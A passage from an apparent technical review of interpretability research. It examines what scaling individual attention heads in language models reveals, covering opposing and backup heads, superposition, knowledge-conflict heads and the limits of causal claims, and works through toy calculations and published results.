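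The linear relationship does not hold outside the natural range. The neuron's measured contribution, averaged over true and false statements, went from −2.9 at $\lambda=1$ to −0.5 at −1, 3.1 at −3, 4.2 at −5 and 4.4 at −7. The response became steeper just outside the natural range and then levelled off. Most other directions levelled off without first becoming steeper.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the naming task in GPT-2 small, with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Earlier work had linked ten heads in the next two layers to this task. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. Five of the seven were backup heads, which count as counterweights even if they never oppose the right name, because their contributions shrink when the name movers get stronger. L10H0 also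 had a slightly negative slope, even though it is a name mover.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained little of these changes. For one prominent neuron each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half the cases it would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one, as happened with all three neurons. These results are compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30% because the interventions differed. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced one meaningful signal with another of similar or larger size.

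The law has a narrower basis than the paper's title suggests. The main experiments cover one type of question, with the answer read from a single token, and the naming task adds ten heads in one small model. The researchers fitted each line at $\lambda=1$, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variance. Because these test values lie between the fitted ones, the result supports a smooth response more than a strictly linear one, and a slightly curved line predicted the test results better. The researchers also acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are inactive in the unmodified model and become active only after an intervention.

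### Whether opposition can bend the curve

If opposing heads push back in proportion to the amplified head's output, the logit difference cannot rise and then fall as the multiplier $\alpha$ grows. Suppose the amplified head adds $2\alpha$ to the logit difference and an opposing head subtracts $0.5\alpha$. The net effect is $1.5\alpha$, which rises steadily with $\alpha$. More opposing heads would lower the slope, and if together they subtracted more than $2\alpha$, the logit difference would fall from the start.

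*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* describes opposition between neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between their contributions is about −0.2, so if both are the same size, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction grows roughly linearly with the earlier layer's contribution. It could explain why steering sometimes needs a very large strength to have any effect, but again, it doesn't explain why the effect would reverse. GPT-2 does not show this pattern between layers, so copy suppression in L10H7 must be a separate phenomenon.

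An opponent that switches on is different. With $\sigma$ the logistic function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, let the net effect be

$$2\alpha-12\,\sigma(\alpha-4)$$

| α | Direct effect | Opposition | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6 | −3.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10 | −8.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 14 | −11.4 | 2.6 |

The net effect peaks near $\alpha=2.7$, falls until about 5.3 and then rises again. Someone who tested only 1, 3 and 5 would report a peak, but with 7 in place of 5 they would probably report that the effect had levelled off.

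Attention can produce this shape. If the amplified head raises the opposing head's attention score for one token in proportion to $\alpha$, and all other scores stay the same, softmax makes the opposing head's attention to that token a logistic function of $\alpha$. This attention cannot exceed 1, so the head's opposition has a ceiling (12 in this example), while the direct effect continues to grow. Final normalisation, which the example leaves out, would flatten the second rise.

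A neuron that switches on at a threshold could cause a longer decline. If it subtracted $3(\alpha-3)$ once $\alpha$ passed 3, the net effect would peak at 6 when $\alpha=3$, then fall to 4 at $\alpha=5$ and 2 at $\alpha=7$. The effect would keep falling until normalisation limited the neuron's input.

An opposing attention head must meet two conditions to cause a reversal. First, its greatest possible opposition, $B$, must be large enough. In the simple case above, if the head's attention to the token is $w$, its opposition grows by $B\,w(1-w)$ for each unit of $\alpha$. This rate peaks at $B/4$, when $w=0.5$, so $B$ must exceed 8 to overcome a direct effect that grows by 2 per unit. Second, the head must give the token less than half its attention in the unmodified model. Above one half, its opposition grows more and more slowly as $\alpha$ increases, so a curve that is rising at $\alpha=1$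 will not turn down later.

L10H7 can push back, but its steep slope within the natural range shows that it already responds strongly at normal strength. Whether its response can grow enough to cause a reversal depends on how much more attention it could give the name.

### What the experiments say about amplification

McDougall and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They added scaled versions of the output of L9H9, one of the name movers, to the residual stream, but only in the input that the negative heads use to compute their queries. The more they added, the higher those heads' attention scores for the correct name became. The part of the output along the name's unembedding vector was enough to cause this increase.

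This shows that the first step still happens under amplification, since a stronger name mover makes the heads that suppress its prediction attend more strongly. But the researchers measured attention scores, and the added signal reached the negative heads only through their queries. The experiment left out the name mover's own growing effect on the output, so it cannot show whether the suppression would outweigh that effect.

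The heads' weights also suggest that opposition works through attention. Ahmad and colleagues compared the slopes of the ten later heads with how closely each head's query, key and value weights align with the name movers' output. Only the alignment of the query weights correlated clearly with the slopes (rank correlation 0.82). Ten heads are too few to confirm that opposition works through attention, but if it does, it should have an upper limit.

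The doses in the dose experiments run from 1, the unmodified model, down to −7, so they weaken and then reverse the core's normal signal but never amplify it. The lines fitted between −1 and 1 do not show what a counterweight would do at $\lambda=2$, especially since they stop fitting below −1.

Still, the doses below −1 offer a hint, because at −7 the core carries seven times the normal difference in favour of the wrong verdict. If opposition readily caused reversals, the push towards the wrong verdict should eventually have weakened. Ahmad and colleagues give the following margins in favour of the right verdict, summed over a true and a false statement:

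| λ | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 18.8 |
| −1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| −3 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| −5 | −6.8 | −5.6 | −15.8 |
| −7 | −12.3 | −7.1 | −23.4 |

The margins fell at every step in all three models. In Gemma the last step changed the margin by only 1.5, compared with 6.7 between −1 and −3, and Qwen's steps also shrank. Llama's did not, and its opposing heads were by far the weakest of the three models'. This fits the idea that opposition flattens a curve without reversing it, but the evidence is indirect because the rest of the prompt still supported the original verdict. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the residual stream's norm also grew with the dose, so dilution may have contributed to the flattening.

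One component in these experiments, the second negative head L11H10 in GPT-2 small, changed direction. As Ahmad and colleagues lowered the dose, its contribution fell until about $\lambda=0.2$ and then rose. They suspected that L10H7, which reads the same name movers one layer earlier, caused this reversal. When they set the output of L10H7 along with those of the name movers, the response of L11H10 became almost linear. A linear fit explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%, and its slope was nearly four times as steep.

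McDougall and colleagues had already found that once L10H7 has suppressed a prediction, less of it remains for L11H10 to suppress. L11H10 therefore receives the name movers' signal both directly and through a head that partly cancels it, and its combined response can bend even where a direct one would not. This is a measured example of an interaction effect, since the bend depends on the state of another component. But the measurement is of one head's contribution as the signal weakens, and the model's final answer could still have changed steadily.

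### Opposition that grows with training

Fine-tuning a model on a task can also strengthen the output of the heads involved. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 examples of the naming task. The logit difference rose from 3.6 in the original model to 11.6 after three passes through the data and 26.8 after a hundred.

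Both the name movers and the negative heads became stronger. The researchers were surprised that the negative heads did, since they might have expected training on the task to weaken heads that lower the right answer's score. They also ablated L9H9 at different stages of training and measured how much the components after it compensated. This self-repair grew roughly linearly during fine-tuning until its behaviour changed abruptly.

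Self-repair could have grown even if the later heads had not changed. If a later head opposes a fixed share of L9H9's output, doubling that output doubles the opposition, and removing L9H9 then removes twice as much opposition. But fine-tuning also changed the later heads. For example, L10H10, originally a backup head, began to act as a name mover, and its direct contribution to the correct name rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The growth in self-repair could therefore come from a stronger signal, stronger opposition or additional backups.

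In a second experiment, Chhabra and colleagues trained the model to give the wrong name, so that "Paul gave a ball to" would continue with "Paul". The name movers began to copy the repeated name, and the negative heads switched to suppressing it. Copy suppression predicts this switch, because a head that suppresses whatever earlier heads copy should change targets when they do.

In the first experiment, opposition grew alongside the name movers while performance continued to improve. This is evidence against the idea that stronger heads always cause enough opposition to reverse their effect. It is weaker evidence about the effect of multiplying a head's output. Training adjusts all the weights together and would tend to correct any opposition that became too strong, while multiplying one head's output leaves every later component with the weights it learned for a signal of normal size.

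Opposition from other heads remains a possible cause of the drop in Llama's binding strength. Heads that push back in proportion to the amplified head's output could have reduced the gains at every multiplier, but they would not have made the curve flatten or turn. To cause the drop, a head would have to do little at normal strength and then increase its opposition quickly between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=3$. Floro and Benedetto did not record the contributions of later components, so there is no evidence yet that such a head exists in Llama.

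## Heads with more than one role

The opposing heads described so far react to what the amplified head writes. Two heads can also oppose each other without either reacting to the other, if each raises the score of a different answer. Researchers tend to call this competition, and they use similar language when a single head does several unrelated jobs or when a head helps on some prompts and hurts on others. These three situations should be distinguished because they affect a dose-response curve differently.

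### Different heads for different answers

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital of France. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, they used gradients to estimate how much each answer depended on each head. Some heads in the middle and late layers mattered mainly for the memorised answer, Paris, and the team named them memory heads. Others mattered mainly for the answer in the prompt, Rome, and became context heads. (Yu and colleagues had already scaled one head of each kind in Pythia-1.4b.)

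Removing context heads raised the share of memorised answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The effect was often smaller on other subjects. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the memorised share from 59% to 98% for capitals, but only from 37% to 51% on a dataset about countries. Jin and colleagues caution that these heads may have other functions.

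Removal corresponds to $\alpha=0$, so these results leave open what amplification would do. Suppose a memory head adds $0.5\alpha$ to the logit of the memorised answer minus that of the prompt's answer, and the context heads subtract a fixed 2:

$$L(\alpha)=0.5\,\alpha-2$$

The model switches to the memorised answer at $\alpha=4$. If the context heads subtracted 3, it would switch at $\alpha=6$, but the slope would still be 0.5. Fixed opposition lowers the line and delays the switch without bending the line. With only two answers, the probability of the memorised one also keeps rising as $\alpha$ increases. This kind of competition can explain why moderate amplification seems to do nothing, but it cannot explain a reversal.

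Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found heads with opposite effects on the same word. Telling models not to mention a word often made it more likely. The researchers disabled each of more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one at a time. By this test, 26.7% of heads raised the forbidden word's probability, 29.7% lowered it and the rest made little difference. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect, and the largest single effects reached about 4 logits.

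The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17. Many of the amplifiers therefore come late enough to receive the suppressors' output, so the opposition between the two groups may not be fixed. Disabling heads one at a time cannot show whether it is, and Mann and colleagues did not scale any heads up.

### Lowering the wrong answer

In GPT-2 small, the heads that favour a true answer over a false one work mainly by lowering the logit of the false answer. On prompts that open with the word "Redefine", such as the iPhone one from *Competition of Mechanisms*, the model prefers the false answer ("Google") to the true one ("Apple") 96% of the time. The most active heads all attend to the false answer, including those that favour the true one.

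Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention of two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, to the false answer by 5. These are the same negative heads that lower the correct name's logit in the naming task. The intervention therefore amplifies copy suppression, which helps here because the copied word is wrong.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 small's most probable answer was wrong on almost half of the original 10,000 prompts even without the false sentence, so they built a cleaner set of 6,098. Among prompts where the model gave one of the two answers, multiplying the two attention weights by 5 raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. The main findings also held in Pythia-6.9B, where the intervention multiplies weights in three heads by 5.

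The result depended heavily on wording. The share of true answers rose from 2% to 31% when "Review" replaced "Redefine", and from 6% to 50% when "Validate" did. It rose from 50% to 94% when a question ("What company developed iPhone?") replaced the sentence to be completed.

That last figure overstates the intervention's success. Across 4,329 questions, false answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. On the other 1,403, the model gave neither answer. Suppressing "Google" evidently makes the model more likely to predict other words as well as "Apple".

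This may explain the decline that Campregher and colleagues measured beyond $\alpha=10$. Once the false answer's logit is below the true answer's, lowering it further doesn't help. But scaling the heads further also amplifies anything else they copy from that position, which could lower the true answer's logit or raise a third word's. Measuring all three logits would show whether this happens.

The results also depended on the subject of the prompt. After the intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones only for vehicles, computers and telecommunications. More than half of the original prompts are about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names in them contain the right answer, as "Honda Aviator" does. The overall result of about 50% thus combines subjects on which the method works well with others on which it mostly fails.

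In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer, while many heads each gave the true answer a little support. Disabling the one head, or multiplying attention weights by 5 in the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They also tried a multiplier of 50 before concluding that they could not find a few decisive heads in this model.

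They suggest that the work may be spread across more heads in Llama, or that their method of finding heads may have missed the important ones. The method measures only what a head adds directly to the logits, so it overlooks heads that act through later layers. Mann and colleagues instead disabled heads, which also captures indirect effects, and found a small set of influential heads in a closely related model. They used a different task, so their result is only weak evidence that the search method missed important heads in Llama.

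### One head, several jobs

A head can also do things that have nothing to do with one another. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe an early-layer head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three:

- The model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- It does the same for long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".
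- At the end of a line, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model work out how long the line is.

Earlier research had studied only the line breaks. To check that the head's roles were distinct, the team examined its queries, keys and outputs, and the examples formed separate clusters in all three. The descriptions of these roles are still incomplete. For example, the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a pattern that would be hard to guess from individual examples.

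Counting a head's roles is harder in later layers. Another head in the same model seemed to specialise in picking answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general role, copying whatever the model has marked as relevant.

Multiplying a head's whole output scales all of its roles at once. Tripling the first head's output to study line breaks also triples what it writes at every year and split word in the text. Scaling several roles together doesn't bend the curve by itself, because a sum of straight lines is still a straight line.

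The curve can bend if the benefit of one job levels off before the cost of another does. Suppose later layers respond less and less to the useful job, and the total effect is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{1+\alpha}-\frac{\alpha}{4}$$

| α | Useful job | Harmful job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3.00 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 3.50 | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 3.75 | −3.75 | 0 |

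The head's net effect peaks at $\alpha=3$, although its useful role never weakens. At $\alpha=15$, the net effect is the same as if the head had been removed.

Floro and Benedetto's tentative explanation for Llama is that its heads retrieve associations more than they control how the model uses them. This could be a case of heads having more than one role, which their selection method does not rule out. To be selected, a head had to help distinguish the two kinds of prompt in at least three of five rounds of cross-validation, but it could also do something unrelated on other text, or even on the same prompt.

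However, their multiplier would not amplify those other roles, because it acts only on what the head takes from the item. A high multiplier also makes the head subtract what it normally copies from other tokens, so a second role that relies on those tokens would weaken and then reverse as the multiplier rises. The head's output still changes linearly, so this too would bend the binding curve only if later layers responded nonlinearly.

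### One feature, several heads

Several heads can also jointly produce something that none of them produces alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. It lets a layer store more associations than it has heads, and makes the right setting for one head depend on the others.

Suppose a model should answer D when only head 1 attends to a certain word, E when only head 2 does, and F when both do. Head 1 adds 3 to the logit of D, −2 to that of E and 2 to that of F. Head 2 adds −2, 3 and 2. When both heads are active, their contributions to D and E largely cancel, while those to F add up. If an experimenter then scales head 1, the result is:

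| Multiplier on head 1 | Logit of D | Logit of E | Logit of F | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 7 | −3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 13 | −7 | 12 | 0.27 |

F depends on head 1, since E wins without it, but it also depends on head 2 to suppress D. Scaling up head 1 doesn't strengthen head 2, so the probability of F peaks near $\alpha=1.3$ and then falls as D overtakes it. Softmax produces this peak in the same way as it did for the earlier rival token. Superposition adds a reason to expect such a rival, which is the answer the amplified head supports when it acts alone.

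Most evidence that trained models work this way comes from small ones. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained attention models on several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task got its own pair of heads, one positive and one negative. With three heads for two tasks, one head served both, as the negative head for the first task and the positive head for the second. Scaling that head would disturb the balance in both tasks, in opposite directions.

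Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, came closer to an amplification experiment. Their two-layer model learned to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. The eight heads in its second layer all attended to the correct label, but none gave it much more than 80% of its attention on average. The team sharpened the attention of one head at a time. This improved the model's answers when the other seven heads in that layer were switched off, but often made them worse when all eight were active.

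The heads' contributions evidently did not simply add up, so testing one head in isolation gave the wrong prediction for the full model. Singh and colleagues call their evidence for superposition preliminary. They also changed the softmax temperature, not the size of the output, so the experiment shows that heads interact but not what an output multiplier would do.

Researchers disagree about how common superposition is in real language models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers down into simpler learned units and reports that about 25% of them span several heads. Luger and colleagues (2026) suspect that some features span several heads but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Both positions can be correct, because a unit learned by decomposition may not match a single feature in the original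 model.

### Heads that change sides

Calling a head a "memory head" or a "context head" implies that it keeps its role from one prompt to the next. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by making the false context more persuasive. Some prompts contained one false sentence about a country's capital, and others added a paragraph of invented support, such as a description of how Beijing embodies the spirit of France.

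In the model Gemma-2b, the team removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much this raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a single false sentence. The table gives the changes in probability for the top four, with heads written as layer and number:

| Answer and false context | Without head 8,0 | Without head 15,6 | Without head 9,3 | Without head 13,5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
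| Prompt's answer, one sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Prompt's answer, paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Memorised answer, one sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Memorised answer, paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Two of the four changed sides. After one sentence, they worked against the prompt's answer, and after a paragraph they supported it. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" because removing them promotes the context's answer. In the terms of Jin and colleagues, they would be memory heads after a single sentence.)

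Whole layers showed a similar pattern. Removing nearly any attention or MLP layer lowered the probability of the memorised answer when the prompt contained no false statement, and raised it after a persuasive paragraph. Removal raised this probability in all three conditions for only 6 of 26 attention layers and 1 of 26 MLPs.

Part of this would happen even if no component changed its role. The memorised answer is very likely without a false statement, but has a probability of only about 0.03 after a persuasive paragraph. Damage that makes the model's answers more random would therefore lower that probability in the first case and raise it in the second. Such damage could also explain why removing heads 9,3 and 13,5 weakened the prompt's answer after a paragraph. But it would not explain why the same removals strengthened that answer after one sentence, when it was usually already the more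 likely answer.

### Interventions that do not add up

If a head's role depends on its input, changing one head can alter what another does. Li and colleagues removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal raised the probability of the memorised answer after a persuasive paragraph. They then removed several heads together. The probability was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.12 with one head removed, 0.24 with three and 0.14 with ten.

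This resembles the earlier example, in which scaling more heads eventually hurts because the later ones are unhelpful, but here each removal helped on its own. The team chose the heads using a small sample, so a few may have been poor choices, but they attribute the decline to heads affecting one another.

They illustrate this with a model of two layers and one head per layer. The first head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second head uses these marks to find a word to copy from the prompt, but it also attends to the subject of a stored fact and writes the corresponding answer. The model gives the copied answer if

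$$e^{C_1}C_3 > e^{C_2}C_4$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the attention scores for copying and recall, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths with which the second head writes each answer.

Removing the first head erases the marks, so the second head stops copying and recalls the fact instead. Testing the heads one at a time would make both look like context heads, because producing the copied answer requires both. But removing both heads also prevents recall of the fact.

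In this formula, multiplying the second head's output by $\alpha$ multiplies both sides by $\alpha$, which scales the gap between the answers but leaves the winner the same for any positive $\alpha$. Multiplying the first head's output by $\alpha$ scales the marks and turns $e^{C_1}$ into $e^{\alpha C_1}$, which can change the winner. In this model, a positive multiplier can therefore change which answer wins only when it is applied to the first head, even though the second head contains both answers.

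JuICE, Li and colleagues' remedy, begins by choosing heads more carefully. It scores each head on four examples under several multipliers and three conditions: no false statement, one false sentence and a persuasive paragraph. It discards any head with a negative score in any condition. Because the score is the sum of the changes in target probability across the multipliers, a head that raises the probability by 0.3 and 0.2 at two multipliers and lowers it by 0.1 at a third would still pass, although Li and colleagues say that using several multipliers ensures "quasi-monotonicity".

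JuICE then runs the model twice. The first run saves the normal outputs of the chosen heads, $H$. In the second run, the method adds a multiple $\beta$ of each saved output to whatever the head now produces, $H'$:

$$\text{two runs: } H'+\beta H \qquad\qquad \text{one run: } (1+\beta)\,H'$$

For a single head the two are identical, because scaling a head doesn't change its own input. They differ when earlier edits have altered $H'$, since a single run also multiplies that alteration. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six subjects, when the aim was to get the memorised answer:

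| Model | Method | No false statement | One sentence | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| | One run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| | Two runs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Unmodified | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| | One run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| | Two runs | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unmodified | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| | One run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
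| | Two runs | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing consistent heads and scaling them in the ordinary way. The second run adds another 7 to 21 points when the prompt contains a false statement. Both methods select heads by the same procedure, so the extra gain is good evidence that scaled heads interfere with one another. This evidence is limited to sets of 5 or 10 heads, and doesn't show that scaling one head further would cause a reversal.

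### Averages over unlike prompts

If a head helps on some prompts and hurts on others, the average can rise and fall even though no single prompt's curve does. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and the logit difference in favour of the right answer is $2\alpha-2$. The other half are easy, but the head works against the right answer, and the difference is $6-\alpha$. The probabilities of the right answer are then:

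| α | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

At first the hard prompts improve quickly, while the easy ones lose margin but don't yet fail. By $\alpha=3$ the hard prompts can improve almost no further, and the easy ones start to fail. The average peaks there, even though the head's effect on each prompt never changes direction.

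The peak also depends on the mix of hard and easy prompts in the experiment. The curve would rise throughout if all the prompts were hard, and fall if they were all easy. Small changes in wording can alter this mix considerably. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested Yu and colleagues' prompts on 31 models and found that rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more.

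Averaging over prompts can also hide opposite effects at a single multiplier. In the study by Mann and colleagues, some of the heads that had little average effect on the forbidden word may have made it more likely on some prompts and less likely on others.

Averaging logit differences instead of probabilities removes this particular peak. In the example, the average logit difference is $2+0.5\alpha$, which rises in a straight line. An average of straight lines is also a straight line, so the peak comes from probabilities being bounded between 0 and 1.

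Averaging therefore explains peaks in accuracy better than it explains the drop in Llama's binding strength. Binding strength averages a logarithmic score, which behaves almost like a logit difference when one of the two groups is much more likely than the other. In that case, averaging over prompts could produce the drop only if the curves for individual prompts already flattened or bent for some other reason. For example, the prompts on which the heads help might level off sooner than those on which they hurt.

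## What a one-multiplier experiment can show about causes

Researchers who scale a head usually want to learn what it does in the unmodified model. The argument that takes them from a curve to such a conclusion tends to run as follows:

1. Scaling changes only this head's signal.
2. The behaviour follows the strength of that signal.
3. No other route produces the change in behaviour.
4. Therefore, the head implements the mechanism behind the behaviour.

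Few papers state these steps explicitly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten interpretability papers for a section on the assumptions behind their causal claims, and none had one. They chose the ten papers by hand, so the result doesn't estimate how common this is across the field. They mainly object that researchers often show that an intervention changes a behaviour and then treat this as proof of why the behaviour changes.

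### Testing the premises

The first premise can fail because of a programming mistake. GPT-2's code concatenates the outputs of a layer's twelve heads and multiplies the result by one output matrix, which mixes them. Editing a twelfth of the vector after this step changes a little of every head's contribution. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct method on a task in which GPT-2 small continued a repeated list of words. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the methods' five most important heads did not overlap. Huang set outputs to zero, but a multiplier applied after the output matrix would have the same flaw.

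If the code is correct, the premise is true where the head writes to the residual stream, but not in later layers, where normalisation, MLPs and other heads all respond to the change.

The second premise depends on the range of multipliers and on the outcome measure. Large multipliers can break the link between signal and behaviour in all the ways described so far, and a poor measure can hide the link even at moderate multipliers. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no intervention could have lowered its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying problems right, so a head could lose much of its effect before the model's top choice changed. The log-probability of the right answer could still change in both cases.

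Floro and Benedetto's experiment shows how the third premise can fail. The chosen heads are one of several routes by which the model comes to favour the culturally associated group, since some MLP neurons also push it towards that group. In three of the four Instruct models, disabling these neurons along with the heads had 1.4 to 1.7 times as much effect on which group the model favoured as disabling the heads alone.

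An intervention can also change behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by editing a direction they believed represented a feature. Editing an unrelated, orthogonal direction changed the behaviour in the same way. A head at $\alpha=10$ might similarly activate neurons that never respond to it at $\alpha=1$.

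Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose an early head computes the answer and a later head only copies it to the last position. Scaling the later head changes only its own signal, the behaviour changes with that signal, and there is no other route, yet the later head did not compute the answer.

### Control, necessity, sufficiency and mechanism

A scaling experiment directly supports only the claim that changing the head changes the behaviour for the prompts and multipliers tested. Stronger claims need other evidence.

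The first causal claim is that the behaviour needs the head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. Only the $\alpha=0$ point on the scaling curve tests this. If backup heads take over (self-repair), the behaviour survives and the head was not necessary, though it may still have produced most of the behaviour in the unmodified model.

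The second is that the head is enough to produce the behaviour. The review's test for sufficiency is to run the model on a prompt that lacks the relevant information and insert the head's output from a prompt that has it. If the behaviour appears, the head's normal output was enough. Amplification is a different test because it raises the head's output above normal while the rest of the model still has all the information in the prompt. A head that makes a model name the right city at $\alpha=10$ may contribute almost nothing at $\alpha=1$.

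The third claim is that the head implements the mechanism. Supporting it requires an account of what the head reads, what it computes and how later components use the result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the parallel case of a steering vector. If a model refuses more often as the vector's strength increases, the vector can control refusal, but the model may still use something else when it computes whether to refuse. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

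Joshi and colleagues also set a stricter standard for necessity than the review does. Their standard is whether the model's output on a particular prompt would have been different without the head. An average over many prompts can't establish this, since a head may be essential on some and irrelevant on others.

### When a head's effect depends on other heads

A head can help when another head is inactive and hurt when that other head is active. The part of a head's effect that depends on the state of other components is called the interaction effect. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a standard way to measure a head's importance includes the interaction effect without separating it out.

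The method compares two prompts. In the naming task, the clean prompt repeats one of two names, and the corrupted prompt uses new names without repeating any. The total effect is the change in logit difference from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The indirect effect is the part of this change that passes through the head under study, and the direct effect is the rest, which passes through the residual stream and other components. To separate them, researchers use activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt but giving the head the output it had on the other.

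Suppose the rest of the model consists of a single other head. Let $x$ be the output of head 1 and $y$ the output of head 2, with each equal to 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and let the logit difference be

$$L=x+2y-1.5\,xy$$

The four possible runs then give:

| | Head 2 corrupted | Head 2 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 corrupted | 0 | 2 |
| Head 1 clean | 1 | 1.5 |

There are two ways to measure the indirect effect of head 1. Inserting its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from 0 to 1. This effect of 1 is the pure indirect effect (PIE). Alternatively, one can start with the clean run and insert the head's corrupted output. The logit difference rises from 1.5 to 2, so the head's normal output was lowering it by 0.5. This effect of −0.5 is the natural indirect effect (NIE), and it is what researchers more commonly measure. The gap between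 the two is the interaction effect (INT):

$$\text{NIE}=\text{PIE}+\text{INT},\qquad \text{INT}=L_{11}-L_{10}-L_{01}+L_{00}$$

The first subscript gives the state of head 1 and the second gives the state of head 2, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Here INT is 1.5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −1.5. The direct effect, measured with head 1 corrupted, is 2. The total effect of 1.5 is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the direct effect and the interaction.

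Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of naming prompts. Their averages for five heads were:

| Head | Role in the naming task | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
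| L5H5 | Helps detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Suppresses the copied name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H6 behaves almost exactly like head 1 in the example. It copies the right name, yet replacing its output in the clean run improves the model's answer on average. L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but ranks twelfth by natural effect. L8H6 and L5H5 show the reverse pattern. Their signals do almost nothing in the corrupted run because no name is repeated there and the heads they interact with have nothing to act on.

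One measure gives the head's effect when the rest of the model has the corrupted input, and the other gives its effect when the rest has the clean input, so neither is the single correct measure. Both are averages, and the effect varies a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier research had assigned to the naming circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than the average effect.

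### Why interactions grow, and when they vanish

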